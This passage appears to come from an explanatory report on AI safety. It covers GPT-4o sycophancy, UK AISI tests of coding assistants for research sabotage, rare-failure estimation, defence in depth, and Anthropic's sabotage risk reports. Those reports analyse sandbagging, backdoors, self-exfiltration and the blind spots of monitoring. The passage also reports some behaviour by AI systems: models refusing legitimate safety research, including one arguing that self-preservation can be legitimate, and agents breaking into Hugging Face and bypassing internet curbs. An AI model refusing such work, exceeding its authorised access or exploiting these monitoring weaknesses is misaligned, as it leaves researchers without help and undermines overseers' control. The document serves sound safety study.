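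OpenAI traced the problem largely to its feedback signals. Training combines scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like an answer. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the mistake more simply as putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

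The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company relied on the good user figures over the testers' vague impression and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If people reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter will do well in both training and the trial. The experts were valuable because they judged the answers by a different standard, the company's own description of how its models should behave.

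OpenAI has since said that it will test specifically for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release, and give more weight to its testers' impressions. These changes suit the failure because they improve how the company judges its models, which it could already retrain and withdraw quickly.

The problem became known within days, partly because flattery is easy to see and many users complained that the praise was absurd. The slanted savings advice from earlier sections would have drawn no such complaints, and high ratings would have reinforced it. A company can't rely on the public to find the faults its signals miss, because the public will mainly find the obvious ones.

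### Testing coding assistants for sabotage

The Institute has also tested directly for the kind of harm the debate sketch is about, an AI system sabotaging research inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as coding assistants in a simulation: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 also played the human user and simulated the results of the assistant's tool calls.

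In each scenario the assistant had to help improve, change or monitor an AI model, and had opportunities to deliberately do the work badly. Souly and colleagues varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the model under study was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. Some purposes were relevant to safety, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself, and others were ordinary, such as improving its mathematics. The tasks included writing training data, summarising experiments and choosing a monitoring system.

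An AI grader marked a small share of the conversations as possible sabotage. People read some of these and found that all the ones they checked were false alarms. In most cases the assistant had made a poor choice for a reasonable reason. The researchers' best guess is that it had occasionally misunderstood the scenario. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

This is some evidence that these models do not tend to sabotage research, but it has limits. Souly and colleagues had no confirmed case of sabotage against which to adjust their grader, so d, the share of real cases it would have caught, is unknown. If a perfect grader found no sabotage in 1,000 test runs, the rate would probably be below 0.3%. A company with 10,000 real runs a month could still have as many as 30 sabotaged ones, and even that limit applies only if the assistant behaves at work as it did in the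 test.

Models may behave differently if they can tell that they are in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered without first reasoning at length, and in 17.1% when it did. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

The simulation was meant to be realistic, and it partly succeeded. When asked to tell simulated runs of ordinary coding tasks from records of real use, the most accurate model was right only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were easier to tell from real records because they involved much more sensitive work. That may be unavoidable, since a test of high-stakes work will look unusual as long as companies mostly use these models for less sensitive tasks.

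UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the results as encouraging initial evidence and proposes, as a next step, searching harder for failures while keeping the tests realistic. The scenarios covered a limited range of research and only one kind of misconduct.

The most common problem was refusal. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, while Opus 4.1 refused much less often and GPT-5 showed no such pattern. Refusals depended most on the purpose of the research. For example, the models sometimes objected that self-preservation can be legitimate, or that a model should be free to report wrongdoing. At other times they said that an AI system should not take part in its own training, or that changing a widely used model required human approval. Whether the model under study was the assistant itself made little difference overall.

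This also happened outside the simulation. Sonnet 4.5 once refused to help the researchers format the scenario descriptions for their report because doing so would assist research on deception.

Refusals to help with safety research resemble a diffuse failure, because a few matter little but many can slow the research down. They are much easier to correct than subtle sabotage, since people notice when they ask for help and don't get it. Deciding which refusals to correct is harder. An assistant that asks for human approval before changing a model used by millions of people may be doing what its developers want, and training that penalises every refusal would teach it to stop asking.

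## Why concentrated failures call for prevention

Better feedback would not have saved the museum's recording, because scoring the agent's command afterwards could only affect later commands. When a failure takes so few actions that nobody can judge them in time, people have to make the failure less likely, make the system unable to cause it, or stop the system before it happens.

How rare is rare enough depends on how much the system does. If it fails at random in a share q of its uses, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

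1 − (1 − q)^N

A failure rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million uses. Lowering that chance to 1% would require a rate of about one in 100 million. The owners of the savings assistant can tolerate a much higher failure rate, but a system that could cause a disaster needs a rate so low that it can hardly be measured.

### Searching for rare failures in training

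Ordinary training uses typical inputs, so it may never include the unusual ones on which the system would fail. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail, and developers then train it on those inputs.

Redwood Research tried this with language models in 2022. Ziegler and colleagues used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophe because they were harmless in reality and easy to recognise. One model added a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt. A second model, the classifier, blocked any sentence it rated as likely to introduce an injury. If a sentence that introduced an injury got past the classifier, it counted as a catastrophic failure.

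The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier let through. In the second, another language model paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that also got through. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. The three rounds produced about 19,000 new training examples.

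After adversarial training, contractors took about twice as long to find a new failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. The failures they found also tended to be milder, with an injury implied more often than described. The classifier was already very reliable on ordinary stories, which nobody had written to fool it. Before adversarial training it missed two of the 2,447 injurious passages in a test set of 100,033, and afterwards it missed two or three.

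Doubling the search time is a real improvement, but half an hour of one person's work is little protection against a catastrophe. The contractors' times may also overstate the classifier's reliability, because the researchers found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves. Much of the reliability came from blocking any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers hardly noticed, because a story can continue in many ways, but a system that has to name the one correct dose of a medicine has no acceptable substitute if that answer is blocked.

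Adversarial training relies on people recognising a failure once they have found it, and on the search covering the kinds of input that cause trouble. The evidence on coverage is mixed. In Redwood's study, training on the earlier attacks gave some protection against the tool-assisted one. But Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that protection against one search method generally carries over poorly to others. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite a 2024 experiment in which a model misbehaved only when its input contained a particular trigger. Standard safety training, including adversarial training, did not remove the behaviour.

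Researchers have since developed a variant called latent adversarial training, which alters the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text itself. Wu and Hilton note that this can work even when the inputs that cause a failure are hard to find.

### Failures too rare to observe

Redwood's test also shows how hard it is to measure success. With 100,000 labelled passages, the best and worst classifiers differed by one mistake. A classifier that missed two in 100,000 passages would still miss about 2,000 in 100 million.

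Clean tests, like clean audits, only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If n tests or reviews find no bad action, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. This is because a true failure rate of q gives a clean record with probability (1 − q)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate they leave open | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
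|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests can't confirm that. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each result, 10,000 tests take about 42 working weeks, and the number of tests in the last row is impractical. The rule also holds only if the tests resemble real use and graders recognise every failure.

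#### Forecasting from small tests

A test can reveal more if it measures how close the system came to failing. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a question that drew a safe answer in the test may occasionally draw a dangerous one later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and the highest probabilities in a set of questions rise predictably as the set grows.

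Suppose a company tests 1,000 questions. The riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the single riskiest reaches 1%. The negative logarithm of the probability has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6, while the questions have become ten times rarer. The method assumes that this continues, so every further factor of ten halves the figure again:

| How rare the question is | Elicitation probability | Negative logarithm | |
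|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 9.2 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4.6 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 2.3 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32% | 1.2 | forecast |

If the company had asked each test question once, it would probably have seen nothing wrong. But among 100,000 questions from users, it should expect one that gets the bad answer about a third of the times it is asked. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest results, using a theory of how the largest values in a sample behave.

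Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models with questions about how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the results. The average error was still about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large.

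Those figures concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test on answers that a model wrote, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues also gave a model many different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, but by 14 points when the model had made no bad choices in the test, which is when a company most needs a forecast.

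A company can also use the forecasts to decide how to search for failures. With a fixed budget, it might generate many test questions with a cheap model or fewer with a better one. Choosing based on the forecasts was right 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the results differed more than 100-fold. Always choosing the option that was usually better would have been right 54% of the time.

Jones and colleagues never forecast to more than 1,000 times as many questions as they tested. Going from 1,000 questions to a billion would be a millionfold increase. They expect the method to extend that far, but nobody has checked. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same pool, whereas real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do.

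#### Estimating without seeing a failure

Some outputs are so rare that repeating a question would not reveal them. A sample of 65,000 inputs will almost certainly contain no example of an output whether its probability is one in ten billion or one in a hundred billion billion, so the sample can't be used to tell these probabilities apart. Wu and Hilton studied this problem in three small language models with one, two and four layers. They asked how often random text of a certain kind would make a model produce a particular next token (a word or part of a word).

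The researchers chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each kind of text. They tested two types of estimation method and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that tend to produce the output, then corrects the estimate for oversampling them. Suppose a method draws suspicious inputs 1,000 times as often as they would normally occur, and 50 of its 10,000 inputs produce the output. Counting each of those 50 as a thousandth of a case gives an estimated rate of one in 200,000.

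Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of an output without an input that produces it. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how often they would combine in an extreme way. One version splits each record into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real runs into about four billion hypothetical ones. The calculation is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

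Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because searching for inputs that produce a given output can fail completely. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. It is still possible to calculate how often that output should occur by treating the function's outputs as random.

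Their other reason is that developers who can estimate the probability of a bad output can also train the model to lower that estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because it means finding inputs that cause bad outputs and training on them. With activation extrapolation, it might reduce failures even if nobody has found an example of them.

A newer method changes the ranking. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability of a rare output by breaking it into a series of less rare steps. If each of nine steps has a one-in-ten chance given the step before, the probability of the whole series is one in a billion. They also criticise how Wu and Hilton scored their methods. The searches often gave a probability of zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton corrected these results using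 a fit to the true probabilities, which a company would not know.

Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depends on which error is worse. When the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, their own method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the older activation method did better, because it tends to overestimate. For a failure that must never happen, overestimating is the safer error, although people will ignore a method that raises too many alarms.

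All these results come from very small models and single tokens. Wu and Hilton admit this is unrealistic, because a company worried about one word could filter it out, whereas the harms people fear involve long series of actions. Parulekar and Liu mention work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that moves closer to real use by estimating how often a model gives a harmful complete answer to a fixed question. For now, nobody can use these methods to certify that an agent's chance of a disaster is as low as one in 100 million.

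### Requiring more steps

Developers can also reduce the harm each action can do. This raises Z, the number of bad actions needed to cause an unacceptable outcome, and developers can do it without estimating how often the system fails.

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and a loss of $1 million would be unacceptable. If the agent can send any sum, one payment could cause that loss, so Z is 1. If the bank refuses payments above $1,000, Z is 1,000. The agent could still send 1,000 payments in a minute, so the bank also allows at most 100 an hour. The loss would then take ten hours, and staff who check the payments every two hours would have four chances to stop it. The model is the same, but the situation is now much closer to low-stakes, and the company can correct mistakes as they appear.

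The limits also restrict honest work. Paying a $50,000 invoice takes 50 payments and half an hour, and a company that needs to pay out $5 million in a day can't, because the limits allow at most $2.4 million.

Erasing the museum's only recording does all its harm at once. People can make such an action reversible, for example by keeping a second copy or delaying every deletion by 30 days. Where that is impossible, they can require a person's approval before the agent acts. Reviewers then see every irreversible step, instead of a random 2%, before any harm is done.

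Approval is practical only while such steps are rare. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them are irreversible and each takes ten minutes to check, one person can check them all in under two hours. If 1,000 are irreversible, the company needs 21 people, and the agent spends much of its time waiting. The company also has to know in advance which steps are irreversible, and the approver has to be able to recognise the bad ones, because any they miss will go ahead.

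The research agent that Buhl and colleagues describe works under strict limits of this kind. Because its data centre is isolated, it can't look anything up or ask a colleague while it works. Buhl and colleagues also warn that Z may fall over time, because continued training could make the agent more capable, and it might then need fewer actions to do the same damage. A limit that was strict enough at first may therefore become too loose.

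Dung and Mai call the cost of making a system safe a "safety tax" and observe that a higher tax gives companies more reason to avoid it. Their extreme example is a rule against building anything better than the AI systems of 2010. Those systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the rule could not last because people would give up too much by following it.

### Stopping

When nobody knows how likely a failure is and no limit seems reliable, a company can stop the system. Stopping it works whatever is wrong with the system and needs no training signal, but someone has to decide to do it in time.

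AI companies did some of this in August and September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' cybersecurity skills and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

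These pauses could prevent a repeat, but they came too late for Hugging Face. They covered training and testing because the agents had done harm during a test, before the company had released anything. Christiano's low-stakes condition excludes training that is itself dangerous, and the events of summer 2026 showed that this exclusion matters in practice.

The value of a pause depends on what people fix during it. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI had started its large run, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause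 with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Stopping a model before release is closer to prevention. In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

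OpenAI also said in September that safety cases should precede further frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. Under such a rule, a company must argue that a run is safe before starting it, instead of going ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop. How much the rule prevents depends on how strong the argument has to be. A company that required a strong case for alignment, which Buhl and colleagues thought was out of reach in 2025, might never start a run, while one that accepted a weak case would rarely stop one. A safety case can also rest on strict limits on the system instead of its alignment, which is probably more realistic for the next few runs.

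### Why layers must fail independently

Since none of these remedies is reliable alone, companies combine them. Engineers call this defence in depth, and nuclear power stations and most other dangerous technologies rely on it. A second layer helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses, which an AI reviewer won't do if it shares the errors of the model it checks. Three layers that each miss 10% of failures together let through 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same ones.

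Real layers probably fall in between. Suppose that 2% of all failures are of a kind that no layer can detect, and that the layers' other misses are independent:

| Layers, each missing 10% | Failures that get through |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% |
| Three, with a shared blind spot of 2% | 2.05% |
| Four, with the same blind spot | 2.004% |
| Three with that blind spot, plus an independent layer that misses 20% | 0.4% |
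| Three, identical | 10% |

Adding more layers of the same kind can't get a company below the 2% that they all miss. A fourth layer that is only half as reliable helps much more if it doesn't share their blind spot.

Dung and Mai examined how far seven training techniques share their weaknesses. They compared the techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail: it costs more than companies will pay, AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly, models learn early in training to feign good behaviour, AI systems collude, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, judging work is no easier than doing it, or a model applies the lessons of its training to new situations in a dangerous way.

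| Technique | What it does | Conditions under which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Trains a model on people's ratings | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Trains a model on another model's ratings | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Trains a strong model with a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Trains models to argue before a judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Adjusts activations linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
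| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but does not act | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | Has people split hard tasks among weaker models and trains on the combined result | 2 | 0 |

The three techniques at the top fit most easily into current practice, but the other two have all five weaknesses of human feedback. Using all three therefore adds much less protection than using three techniques with different weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalisation is the only weakness that Dung and Mai clearly assign to both. That weakness affects every technique except Scientist AI, and it matters most for concentrated failures, because a company can't wait to see how a model behaves in new situations when the first mistake could be a disaster.

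The counts are only a rough guide. They rest on the authors' judgement, which they call exploratory and uncertain, and they weight likely and unlikely conditions equally. The discussion of iterated amplification also mentions deception and collusion as possible problems, and including them would raise the count for iterated amplification to four.

Dung and Mai left out monitoring, testing and other protections that do not depend on training, but they think these are promising as further layers because they work so differently from training. With the payment limit in the earlier example, the bank refuses a payment of $1 million whether the agent misread an invoice, learned the wrong lesson in training or behaved well only while developers were watching. Human approval is less independent of training if the people who approve an agent's actions also rated its answers in training, because they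 will probably miss the same things both times.

### Carrying low-stakes methods into high-stakes settings

The debate safety case from the previous section depends on low stakes in two ways. It assumes that unacceptable harm requires many bad actions, which is false by definition when the stakes are high. It also relies on continued training to keep the error rate steady while the agent is in use, but in a high-stakes setting one error may do all the damage before any retraining. Buhl and colleagues have two ideas for extending the argument to cover such settings.

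One option is to judge candidate actions before the agent takes any. Each action the agent proposed would be assessed through debate, and training would continue on these assessments to keep the error rate among candidates at ε. Generating many candidates for each decision could then reduce the remaining risk. For example, suppose ε is 1% and the agent acts only on a proposal that at least three of five independent candidates support. Even if all the bad candidates agree, the agent would act on a bad proposal only about once in 100,000 decisions.

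However, candidates from the same model may all make the same mistake, which would leave the rate at 1%. Even if their errors were fully independent, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one bad decision among 10,000 irreversible ones. Buhl and colleagues accept that this idea might restore the claim about a steady error rate, but would go only part of the way towards showing that the remaining errors are tolerable.

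Buhl and colleagues also suggest reusing evidence that the low-stakes case already needs. To show that an agent is not holding back in training, developers may need a method for finding situations where it would behave badly. The same method could help them build training situations so close to real use that the agent meets few surprises later. They also argue that a proven limit on the error rate should in practice make people much more confident that the agent is aligned, or at least not badly misaligned.

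This last step seems the weakest, because limiting the number of errors doesn't control where they occur, and when the stakes are high, one error in the wrong place is enough to cause a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues say they are "far from confident" in these techniques but think they are worth a serious attempt. They also expect that the low-stakes condition will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, so the extension would have to work for those systems.

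## How AI developers' risk reports use the distinction

When Anthropic releases a new Claude model, it has to judge which failures the model could plausibly cause and which safeguards would stop them. Since October 2025 it has published its reasoning in risk reports, which sort failures partly by how many bad actions they would require. Two people who had worked on these ideas at Redwood contributed to the first report, a pilot. Fabien Roger, who had defined concentrated failures with Greenblatt, was one of its four authors, and Daniel Ziegler, who had led the project on rare failures, was one of its two internal reviewers.

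The method appears in most detail in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The report's subjects include sabotage, in which a model uses the access an organisation has given it to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, raising the risk of a later catastrophe. The model might do this because it has a lasting dangerous goal, because an unusual situation triggers one, or because it makes an innocent mistake at a critical moment.

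Anthropic describes eight pathways by which this could happen. Each is an intermediate outcome, such as unreliable safety research, that could make a catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's example of "much more likely" is a 50% relative increase, which would raise a 2% chance to 3%.

### Frequency and complexity

Anthropic rates each pathway on frequency, which is how often the model would have to misbehave to bring about the outcome, and complexity, which is how difficult the hardest single act would be. It then rates how much each protection adds to its confidence that the pathway is not a major risk. Two protections apply to every pathway: the model's apparent lack of inclination to misbehave, and monitoring, including related checks such as code review.

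| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Weight on lack of inclination | Weight on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Backdoors in code that help later models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
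| Copying itself out of the company and operating alone | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running unauthorised inside the company for a long time | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

Frequency is close to Z, the number of bad actions needed. Complexity has no counterpart in Greenblatt and Roger's classification, which depends on whether people see a bad action and recognise it. Anthropic also asks whether the model could carry out the action, and whether it would make visible mistakes while trying.

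In the first two rows, the target is Anthropic's own research on making AI safe. In diffuse sandbagging, the model would do this research somewhat worse than it could, through many small acts. Each act would be easy, but it would take a very large number of them to do serious harm. In targeted sabotage, the model would interfere with a few important experiments or systems. Anthropic considers this difficult because it tries not to rely heavily on any one result and checks its findings more carefully when more depends on them. Someone who saw such an act would probably recognise it as wrong, but the acts might be rare enough for people to miss.

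Other pathways lie between these two. The mislabelled batch of training data described earlier did its harm with one action, but Anthropic's concern here is a change to a later model's goals. It expects that to take far more data than one conversation could produce, because the later model also learns from large amounts of sound data. Anthropic gives a low frequency rating to a model copying itself out of the company, because this would begin with a few highly suspicious acts. It gives a moderate rating to the model keeping itself running outside, which would take sustained effort. The same failure would be concentrated at the start and more diffuse later.

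Anthropic puts all eight pathways, including the diffuse ones, under a heading about "high-stakes" sabotage. It uses the term more loosely than Christiano does. Anthropic counts safety research as high-stakes because a great deal depends on the results, though the research may well be low-stakes in Christiano's sense, since most individual pieces of work matter little.

### Why frequent misbehaviour should show in testing

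A model that deliberately did poor work on thousands of unrelated tasks would need a goal that persisted across them, which Anthropic calls a coherent misaligned goal. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for such goals by putting the model in simulated scenarios, studying its internal workings and monitoring trial use, and found no evidence of any. A rare harmful act doesn't require a lasting goal and might only need an unusual situation that the tests didn't include. Anthropic calls misalignment that appears only in certain situations context-dependent misalignment.

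The formula for random audits applies to tests too. If r is the share of situations in which the model misbehaves, and testers always recognise it, m tests reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − r)^m:

| Share of situations in which the model misbehaves | Chance of seeing it in 100 tests | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

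A hundred tests are therefore good evidence against a failure in the top row and almost none against one in the bottom row. This is the main reason Anthropic relies strongly on the model's inclinations when assessing diffuse sandbagging but only moderately when assessing targeted sabotage. Testers can also recognise the behaviour more easily than colleagues who meet it at work, because they design the task and know what a good answer looks like.

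The weakest part of the argument is the calculation's assumption that the model behaves the same in tests as it does elsewhere. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company has since said its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company is trying to make its tests more realistic, but admits that its ways of measuring the problem are imperfect. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a thousand tests could be less informative than the table suggests.

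For complex acts, Anthropic relied more on the limits of the model's abilities. Opus 4.6 was unreliable on difficult tasks, so Anthropic expected it to make visible mistakes if it attempted complicated sabotage. Anthropic said that a handful of unambiguous attempts could lead it to withdraw the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely.

This makes rare acts easier to stop than their frequency rating implies. The rating reflects how many acts the outcome would require, but a model that usually fails would need more attempts. Monitoring that caught only 20% of attempts would have a 67% chance of catching at least one of five, and an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. Anthropic similarly says that catching even a low percentage of targeted sabotage attempts would probably be enough. The argument doesn't hold for a model that can succeed on its first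 attempt.

### Why monitoring is weak when there are many bad actions

Anthropic rates monitoring as weak protection against diffuse sandbagging and moderate protection against targeted sabotage, even though diffuse sandbagging takes thousands of acts and so gives monitors many chances to catch it. Its automatic monitors checked at least 10% of the prompts that most employees gave to Claude Code, its coding tool. At that rate they would almost certainly check many of the bad actions.

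The explanation is that each act of diffuse sandbagging would look like ordinary poor work. A reviewer might notice that some code is slow or that an idea led nowhere, and still have no reason to think the model could have done better. In the earlier formula, p is at least 10% and n is large, but d, the chance of recognising a bad action, is close to zero. Anthropic's plan to respond to a handful of unambiguous attempts would also help little, because none of the attempts would be unambiguous.

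Reviewers could instead compare the model's error rate with an honest model's, as with the savings assistant, but only if they know the honest rate. If a model doing its best could make serious mistakes in 4% to 9% of research tasks, 80 serious mistakes in 1,000 tasks could come from a model doing its best, and checking another 10,000 tasks would not show whether it is. Anthropic says that areas of research differ so much in difficulty that it is not confident it would notice sandbagging by comparing performance across them.

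Its automatic monitors also read the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Anthropic thinks it fairly likely that a model that regularly held back would mention this in its reasoning often enough for someone to notice. Anthropic is less confident of this for simple acts, which need little reasoning, than for complicated plans.

Anthropic lists two other weak protections against diffuse sandbagging. One is that people still took part in all critical research, so Anthropic estimated that selective sandbagging was unlikely to make a particular experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long. A two-week experiment might then take up to eight weeks, a serious delay that colleagues would probably ask about.

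Anthropic also trains its models on a wide range of coding and machine learning tasks and rewards them for doing well, which works against sandbagging on those tasks and probably, to some extent, on safety research. Training is the usual remedy for diffuse failures, and it can correct poor work even if nobody knows why the model did poorly. But it requires tasks that developers can check, and Anthropic did not train Opus 4.6 directly on safety research.

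Monitoring is also weak for two other pathways. If a model ran without authorisation inside the company, even one success could have serious consequences, so monitors would have few chances to catch it. When governments use Claude, Anthropic cannot see most of what happens. The three weak ratings therefore correspond to different parts of the earlier analysis: bad actions that are hard to recognise (a low d), a small number of actions needed (a low Z) and little review by Anthropic (a low p). A better classifier would help most with the first problem, and more access would help most with the third.

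### How firm the ratings are

Anthropic describes the frequency and complexity ratings as its "rough sense" of what each pathway would require. It assigns no probabilities to words such as "strong" or "very low", and some ratings are hard to reconcile. Its account of monitoring is nearly the same for research at other AI developers and for decisions in governments. In both cases, it says it can see much less than it can inside the company, but the people using the model would have a fairly good chance of noticing something clumsy. Yet it rates this protection as moderate for other developers and weak for governments. Anthropic does not explain the difference, though clumsy code may be easier to notice than clumsy advice.

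How well the monitoring works is also partly a guess. As of February, Anthropic had tested some of its automatic monitors but not the whole process from a bad action to a human response. In April it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it corrected the text to make clear that it had stress-tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

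Some of these uncertainties matter more for one pathway than for another. In an invented example, a model has a 1% chance of being inclined towards diffuse sandbagging, and other safeguards would fail half the time if it were, so the risk is 0.5%. The same model has a 10% chance of attempting targeted sabotage at some point, and safeguards would fail 5% of the time, so that risk is also 0.5%.

If the tests had missed something and the first model's chance of a bad inclination were really 4%, the risk of diffuse sandbagging would rise to 2%, and monitoring would do little to reduce it. If monitoring were half as good as hoped, so that safeguards failed 10% of the time against targeted sabotage, the risk of targeted sabotage would double to 1%. The risk estimate for the diffuse pathway depends almost entirely on having judged the model's inclinations correctly. This is the problem of layered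 protection from the previous section, where a pathway with one strong protection and several weak ones is poorly protected if the strong one fails.

Anthropic claims that its eight pathways, together with others that the same protections would address, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. It doesn't claim that the list is complete, and says that nobody understands the range of such risks deeply.

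### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot, which covered the models in use in the summer of 2025. The pilot listed nine pathways, starting with the four in the table above. Anthropic (2025) rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, and thought the same of the other models the report covered.

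METR had more reservations about the next report, Anthropic's sabotage analysis of Opus 4.6. Anthropic published it in February 2026 as a separate document, *Sabotage Risk Report*, and included almost the same text in the longer risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, and recommends its review of the earlier version because that is the one it received first.

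METR still reached a reassuring overall conclusion, but it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said that its confidence depended partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. METR kept both reservations in its review of the March version.

Weeks of uneventful use are good evidence against misbehaviour that is common and easy to recognise. They also suggest that the model has no unnoticed abilities, which supports the argument that it would fail at complex acts. But diffuse sandbagging would cause no publicly visible incident, and the best opportunities for targeted sabotage arise inside Anthropic. METR's extra reassurance about these two pathways, which the table contrasts, is therefore mostly indirect.

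### As Claude takes on more research

In February, Anthropic argued that serious sabotage would be very unlikely if people reviewed and reworked everything its models did, but highly plausible if models did important technical work with very little human oversight. Opus 4.6 was still closer to the first case. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought better tools could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, though their median estimate was that it raised their productivity by 100%.

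Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. METR had access to confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

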